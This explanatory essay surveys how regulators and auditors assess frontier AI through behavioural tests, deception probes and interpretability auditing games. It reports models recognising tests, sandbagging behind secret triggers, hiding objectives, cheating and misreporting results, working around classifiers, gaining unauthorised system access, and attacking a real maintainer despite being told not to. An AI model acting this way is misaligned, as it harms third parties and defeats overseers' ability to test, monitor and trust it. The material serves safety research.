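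Sixteen rows are amber, and three are red (SB 53, SB 1047 and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems). Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, gets a partial green, because it is mostly limited to claims that tests can settle, such as whether a system meets a stated standard of robustness. The remaining row, a United Nations resolution, has no grade.

These grades depend a good deal on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four rows (Article 55, SB 53, AI Verify and the Chinese measures) against the text of the law or official material, and relied on secondary sources for the rest. For example, they grade the EU Code of Practice as presuming only black-box access, although the Code lists activations and gradients among the things an outside evaluator might need.

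The red grade for SB 53 is also debatable. Seth and Sankarapu note that the law accepts test results and documents, which require no access to a model's internals. They grade it red because they think its reports would be meaningful only if developers could establish, among other things, that a model has no hidden objectives. SB 53 does not explicitly require this. If it is read as a disclosure law, the gap between what it requires and what the accepted evidence can show is much smaller. They also write that the law has no civil penalties, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

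Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly normative. To test it, they changed the grades of five debatable rows, and they report that 17 of the 21 instruments still had a gap for at least one kind of claim. Both work at Lexsi Labs, which does interpretability research and could gain if regulators began asking for interpretability evidence. The inventory is more useful as an argument about what laws should require than as a measurement of what they do require. It still shows how often governments express concern about loss of control or deception but accept evidence that can reveal little about either.

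### Why regulators settled on behaviour

Many of the rules concern capabilities. SB 53 asks companies to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the European Commission considers capability evaluations when it decides which models need closer supervision. Behavioural tests suit such rules, but they are a weaker basis for rules about loss of control, because that risk also depends on a model's disposition.

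Outputs are also easier to explain than a model's internal activity. If a model gives a tester working instructions for making a nerve agent, a judge can understand the problem from the transcript, perhaps with a chemist's help. If an auditor reports that a certain internal feature was unusually active, the judge needs one expert to explain the feature and probably another to check the explanation. A developer who stands to lose a product launch is likely to dispute what both experts say.

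Developers prefer tests that don't require access to a model's internals, because they worry about the theft of weights and about revealing methods to competitors. SB 1047 would have required third-party safety determinations, whereas SB 53 relies on disclosure. Seth and Sankarapu say industry welcomed this change for its flexibility. But developers' resistance can't fully explain the reliance on behavioural evaluations. The EU's Code already contemplates access to activations, and the Commission can legally demand access, yet neither has produced a standard test of a model's internals.

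The most important reason is probably that there is no accepted measure for a model's internals. A legislator who wanted evidence from internals would have to specify what to measure and what result is good enough. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that people overseeing high-risk systems must be able to "correctly interpret" their output, but sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a map highlighting the words a model attended to might satisfy the rule, even if it poorly explained why the model answered as it did.

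Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless put more of the blame on limited access. They think some methods already work, such as linear probes that detect deceptive answers in experiments, but that independent evaluators lack the access to run them. That may be true for a narrow claim about a particular model, but it is far from a measure that a regulator could apply to every developer. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap alone. They cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes, and Google DeepMind's shift away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

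Habit may also be a reason. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" in which the rush to deploy, national competition and the convenience of simple tests all favour behavioural evidence. They think it reasonable to expect that once one government accepts such evidence, the next will too, but they don't claim to have proved it. Lawmakers who faced the same shortage of methods could easily have written similar rules without copying each other.

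### The same choice in proposals to slow AI down

Recent proposals for pacing AI development might have broken this pattern, since they aim to hold back models that people don't understand well enough. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Stanciuc (2026) reported this in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* as a call for a shared metric across the industry. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more generally for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

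Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The probability of the whole text is the product, 1/64. Perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, the same as if the model had given each token a probability of 1/4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

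The measure requires only the probabilities that a model assigns, not a theory of what happens inside it. Developers can calculate it for every model they train, and it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. However, Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

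Comparing different developers' models is harder than comparing one developer's models over time. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a second model also gave the text above a probability of 1/64, but divided it into two tokens, its perplexity would be the square root of 64, or 8. That is twice the first model's perplexity, even though both models predicted the text equally well. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would still need to agree on which text to use.

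Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems and behaving well.

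Figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show that a model's loss can be a poor guide to its capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

Kaplan also thinks a developer could evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

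In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

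Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These would cover much of what perplexity misses, but people would still assess them mostly by watching what models do. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers could go past a limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This condition is the more interesting part of the proposal for interpretability, because perplexity can show that a developer has reached the limit but not that the developer understands the model well enough to continue.

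Amodei's outline for legislation gives outsiders more to examine. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles in more detail:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or started using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
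- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even a model's internal use.
- All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build its successors.
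- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. None of the five principles, as Stanton reports them, requires developers to produce evidence from a model's internals. Mandatory testing could include such evidence, and embedded evaluators might be well placed to gather it, but a developer could apparently satisfy all five principles with behavioural tests and good records. Amodei runs a company with a large interpretability team, so unfamiliarity with the methods probably doesn't explain the omission.

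### Where behavioural evidence is enough

Behavioural evidence may be the right kind for most of the claims that regulators deal with. A bank can check whether a model treats loan applicants differently by sex by submitting matched applications and comparing the decisions. A regulator can check whether a model can find software vulnerabilities by giving it software to examine. Reading the model's activations might help explain the results, but neither the bank nor the regulator needs to do this to reach a decision.

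Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are sufficient for showing that a capability is present and for checking stated limits on bias or robustness. They object to relying on these tests for a small group of claims about what a model lacks, mainly that it has no hidden objective and isn't deceiving its testers. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test can produce the same results as a model that has none.

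Defenders of behavioural testing can argue that regulators never have certainty. Aviation authorities approve aircraft based on tests and a documented safety argument, and Amodei proposes the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model for AI regulation. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know much about how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Nobody has a comparable list of failures and conditions for AI models. This reply is persuasive when the concern is hidden objectives, but much less so when it is a chatbot's error rate on tax questions.

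Another option is to restrict what a model can do instead of assessing its objectives. In this approach, called AI control, a developer designs safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to defeat them. A regulator would then test the safeguards, largely by attacking them. Seth and Sankarapu think this answers a different question, because it limits the risk only while the safeguards hold. A regulator might accept that for a model running on the developer's own servers, but the safeguards would offer little protection once the weights had been stolen or published.

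Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to state what behavioural evidence can establish and treat absence claims separately. They also propose a voluntary pilot in which outside evaluators would reproduce a few kinds of internal evidence. If the pilot failed, they would want governments to narrow the claims developers must support rather than accept weak internal evidence in place of weak behavioural evidence.

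## What can behavioural tests not establish?

Behavioural tests can prove that a model has an ability. They can also establish an upper limit on how often a clearly defined failure happens, as long as the tests resemble the situations people care about. Claims about hidden objectives and deception are harder to test, because the model may be able to detect the test.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

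Suppose an auditor gives a model 3,000 independent tasks, drawn at random from the kind of work it will do, and the model never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 successes is (1 − *p*)^3000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than about once in a thousand tasks. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million tasks, the auditor would need about three million tasks without a failure.

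A limit of one failure in a thousand may be acceptable for a chatbot that answers tax questions, but it would allow 1,000 failures a day from an agent that carries out a million tasks daily.

Repeating the same test adds less evidence than the number of trials suggests. If the 3,000 trials are 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the auditor has only 100 independent trials and a limit of about 3%. The limit also depends on how many failures are noticed. A grader that misses half of them doubles the original limit from 0.1% to 0.2%. Failures can be easy to miss. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in which an automatic grader flagged some of the model's solutions as cheating. Peralice at first took the flags for mistakes because the model's explanations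 were so convincing, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

Outsiders often can't do this arithmetic for a developer's published results because they don't know enough about the trials. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with them, and found 21% directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests, and lack of access to the material needed for checking. The sample is small and the scoring scheme is Chaudhury's own, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

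Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. Better reporting would help others reproduce the check, but it wouldn't fix a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

### When a model recognises the test

If a model misbehaves at some rate in real use but never when it recognises a test, only the trials it fails to recognise can reveal the misbehaviour. If it recognises half the trials, 3,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 1,500 unrecognised ones.

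| Share of trials the model recognises as tests | Upper limit on its failure rate in real use after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 100% | None |

In the last row, the model produces the same test results as one that would never misbehave, and more trials wouldn't distinguish the two. Auditors usually don't know which row describes the model they are testing.

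Models now commonly recognise when they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. An early study from Apollo Research and MATS, a research training programme, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reported that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations. Developers now report on the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite. The rate was higher in scenarios about topics such as resisting shutdown, where auditors most need a trustworthy result.

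Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found that awareness of a test appeared to shape something Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the system card gives little idea of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

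In a small experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal signs of recognition and written mentions of it don't necessarily go together. It also found that altering the activations of several open models to strengthen those signs made the models more likely to mention being tested, though the size of the effect varied between them.

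### When a model recognises the tester

A model's behaviour can also depend on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues that gave Claude models 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary members of the public. The models did four tasks unrelated to the user's identity: predicting their own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating their chance of solving a hard problem, grading an answer, and responding to a borderline request.

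The average effects were small. With users identified as well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some identities had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Of 24 models from several companies tested with Askell's identity, 22 reported lower confidence in their own conduct than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

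Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in this, and shifts of a point or two would rarely change the outcome of an audit. They are more worried that tests using made-up names and companies could miss behaviour that depends on a real person. A model might also behave differently for an auditor than for the public because the auditor logged in with a work email address.

Most of the newer models rarely mention the user's identity in their visible reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 30% of cases, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

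### A replay of a real attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5, which was run 43 times in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that a human rejected the code. Investigators found no real-world harm.

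In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack to find out whether the model had made an honest mistake. When a long task produces more text than a model can handle, a summary replaces the earlier part. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue, while a simulator generated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer.

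After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section reading "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions depended on the exact question. A model's answers about an action in an interview can be a poor guide to whether it will take that action during a long task.

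The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They looked at the reasons models gave in their visible reasoning for not going through with it.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
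| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked impractical, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. It was one of the models that often continued the attack in the replay. The low figure for Mythos 5.1 also depends on the test. eWeek reports that Anthropic's simulations found severely harmful actions in about 30% of that model's runs, a hundred times AISI's figure. Both figures could be accurate because the tests were different.

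The newer Anthropic models look much safer than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, far less often than the newer models. A model that suspects such a test may behave better than it would in real use, while one that only thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse because it sees nobody to harm. GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret.

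### Low scores on purpose

A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is meant to reassure, but a model may deliberately fail tasks it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model fails every question about making a pathogen, the auditor sees the same results whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. But Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no sandbagging is therefore somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for a model without those skills.

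### How far better testing has narrowed the gap

Defenders of behavioural evaluation can reply that these are faults of particular tests. Better elicitation is one remedy, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that closer access has helped Apollo Research and OpenAI to achieve it. But better elicitation still can't prove that a property is absent.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setting whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. In this setting, UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by three Claude models. That is stronger evidence than finding no sabotage in a test that models can easily recognise, although the institute warns that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success. In later tests, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage. But when it placed models in the middle of sabotage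 that was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

Monitoring models in use can catch failures too rare for a test to find. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, a test of 3,000 trials would have at most about a one-in-four chance of showing even one case. But monitoring finds a problem only after it has happened, sometimes long after. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case among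 them, dating from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that they could have understood the incident in AISI's investigation without the model's visible reasoning. But in the replay, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 was asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the person was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

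Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect anyone to be watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both points are sound, because ordinary use gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested but may never include the rare situation that worries an auditor.

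### What is left for model internals

Auditors still need to distinguish a model with no inclination to misbehave from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test. If they could find the activations that represent "this is a test", they could suppress them, repeat the trials and see whether the model's behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a small open model. Altering the model's activations made it worse at telling tests from real use, and harmful requests succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often on a safety test, while random changes had no such effect.

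Low scores on dangerous tasks pose a similar problem. Here the auditor would look for signs that the model had the knowledge and withheld it. In both cases, the method must give different results for models that behave identically in the test, and the auditor must know how often the method is wrong.

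## What have audits that used model internals found?

Researchers have tested tools that read a model's internals mainly in auditing games, where they plant a property in a model and ask someone else to find it. These tools have helped auditors in several games, but in most of those, a simpler method such as clever prompting or a little further training did as well or better.

### The first large auditing game

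In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective. They trained it on documents about supposed faults of reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. One such fault was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded, and it refused to admit this when asked.

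Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. Those three had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. Seth and Sankarapu cite the exercise as a success for interpretability, but the training data described the reward models' faults outright, so a team could work out most of the answer with a text search.

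None of the teams had the weights without the data. An outside auditor could easily be in that position if a developer shares the weights but keeps the data private. The game is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

### The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest over five models. A red team trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a secret trigger, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify those two. The red team could also train odd behaviors into any of the models, to test whether the blue team would wrongly flag one that wasn't underperforming on purpose. In the first phase, the blue team had the weights and 160 person-hours. It could read activations, but it couldn't train the models or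 use gradients.

The percentages below are the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging. They are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

| Model | What it really was | First phase | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one cybersecurity task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
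| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged only Oak correctly in the first phase, and it recommended Cedar as the one model fit to deploy. Cedar imitated a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural.

The blue team's linear probes had pointed to Cedar. The team had trained them to distinguish activations recorded when a model was told to be honest from those recorded when it was told to be dishonest, and Cedar's scores were high across many tasks. The team didn't trust this result enough to act on it, because the probes also fired when Baobab used double negatives and raised suspicion of Maple. The team had calibrated the probes on a small set of ordinary conversations, which caused the false alarm about Maple. Taylor and colleagues later found that a larger and more varied set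 would have prevented it.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained each model it tested on a single correct solution to a task. Cedar's scores jumped, which revealed that it was sandbagging. But Baobab, an honest model, also improved, by 10 percentage points on a science test, so the team continued to suspect it. The team ran out of time before trying the method on the one task where Oak sandbagged. Later analysis found that training on a single example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The blue team finished with two correct answers out of five.

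The blue team got more from its white-box access by training the models further than by interpreting their internals. Further training requires white-box access, but seeing that it raises a test score doesn't require interpreting activations.

Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. The red team could give its models behaviours that it expected to confuse the probes, such as the double negatives, but the rules barred it from optimising the models directly against detectors that read activations, which a dishonest developer could also do.

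### AuditBench and its automated auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, because people can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. The researchers built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours ranged from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

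With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best additions didn't look inside the model at all. In each case a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the agent read the results:

- The model continued a piece of raw text, outside the usual chat format (58.0%).
- The model wrote the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%).
- The helper wrote the opening words of the model's answer, and the model had to continue from there (51.6%).

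Tools that use model internals helped audits of some models and hindered audits of others. Sheshadri and colleagues averaged results across five such tools, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which changes a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Change in success rate with an internal tool |
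|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | Roughly none |
| Documents describing it | A stronger method that also penalised confessions | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | A stronger method that also penalised confessions | −3.8 points |

The tools helped most with the models that were already easiest to audit. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which row of the table that model belonged in.

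The most encouraging case was a model that criticised proposals to regulate AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. The sparse autoencoder helped because it showed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. But the agent also succeeded in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools, so an auditor without access to the model's internals could have found the same behaviour.

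The agent also failed to follow up strong evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. Steered models often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

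Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might make better use of the tools, but later work hasn't yet shown a clear improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that activation oracles still give auditing agents no clear gains.

### When the model doesn't explain itself

Prompting may do well in these trials partly because the models' outputs reveal too much. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how often models with planted biases mentioned those biases in their visible reasoning. The more often a model did so, the better an auditor did with black-box tools alone (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools should matter more when a model's outputs omit or misrepresent what the auditor is looking for.

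Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. The decisions followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. Some copies learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it. An auditing agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others, with or without the output of one tool that reads the model's internals.

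When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements on the gradient-based tools.

Zhong and colleagues think the other tools mostly detected which facts were present in a case, whereas gradients tracked the facts that drove the decision. Similarly, a probe can detect the name "Acme" in a model without showing whether the model favours Acme.

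They also prove an upper limit on what any internal tool can add. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the new case, the model's past decisions and its explanation already provide. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(*I*/2), with *I* measured in natural units of information. If the tool only repeats what prompting has already revealed, *I* is zero and so is the gain. An impressive reading of a model's internals is therefore little evidence of the tool's value until somebody has tried to get the same information by prompting the model.

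### Deception probes

A probe that flags lies would be more useful to an auditor than one that needs a skilled investigator. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research described such a probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a linear probe on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested it on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in more realistic situations such as concealing insider trading. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

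AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a random deceptive response a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose three deceptive responses score 9, 7 and 4, while three honest ones score 6, 3 and 2. The deceptive response scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one deceptive and one honest response, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

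AUROC measures how well a detector ranks responses, but an auditor also has to choose a threshold above which to flag a response as a lie. With a threshold of 6.5, this detector flags two of the three lies and none of the honest responses. To catch the third lie, the auditor has to lower the threshold below 4, and the detector then also flags one of the three honest responses.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. Seth and Sankarapu report that it then caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. In the game between two developers, a detection probability of 0.95 and a false-alarm probability of 0.01 would be ample. However, the probe's figures are for single responses from one model in situations the researchers had set up, and they don't measure how often an inspection would catch a dishonest developer. The researchers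 concluded that the probe wasn't yet a robust defence against deception.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code didn't match the published method. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The error didn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

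Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors on a wider range of models. When they prompted 31 open models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones. They also trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One, for example, assumed every user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender.

The probes did much worse on these trained liars. The scores here are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52. A new probe, which read the activations while the model answered "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another AI model that read the liars' visible reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only the trained models' responses whose reasoning clearly showed the belief.

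Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several. They think the detectors are currently far from being able to support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has that goal". A developer who wanted to prove that a model has no hidden objective would need something like that claim.

### Better probes on larger models

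Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reported much better results. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, and their most complex probes read several layers and many tokens at once. In one set of tests, an AI agent had a legitimate task and, in some runs, a secret harmful one. On the largest Qwen model they studied, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than an AI monitor that read the agent's actions, with a false-positive rate of 1% for both.

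On one of the two test sets, the strongest detectors of each kind had AUROCs only about a point apart (98.7% against 97.7%), which shows how much a small difference in ranking can matter at a strict threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds on the test data, which nobody could do in real use. They also didn't compare the probes with monitors that can read the agent's reasoning.

Another experiment is closer to the problem of hidden objectives. Two models give the same denial that they have a certain goal, but only one is lying, so no reader could tell which from the transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe this way on eight models, including seven from Cooney and colleagues. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. Weaker probes therefore partly explain Cooney and colleagues' poor results.

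A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The method needs only grey-box access, so an auditor could use it without seeing any activations, although a developer could presumably train a model to defeat it.

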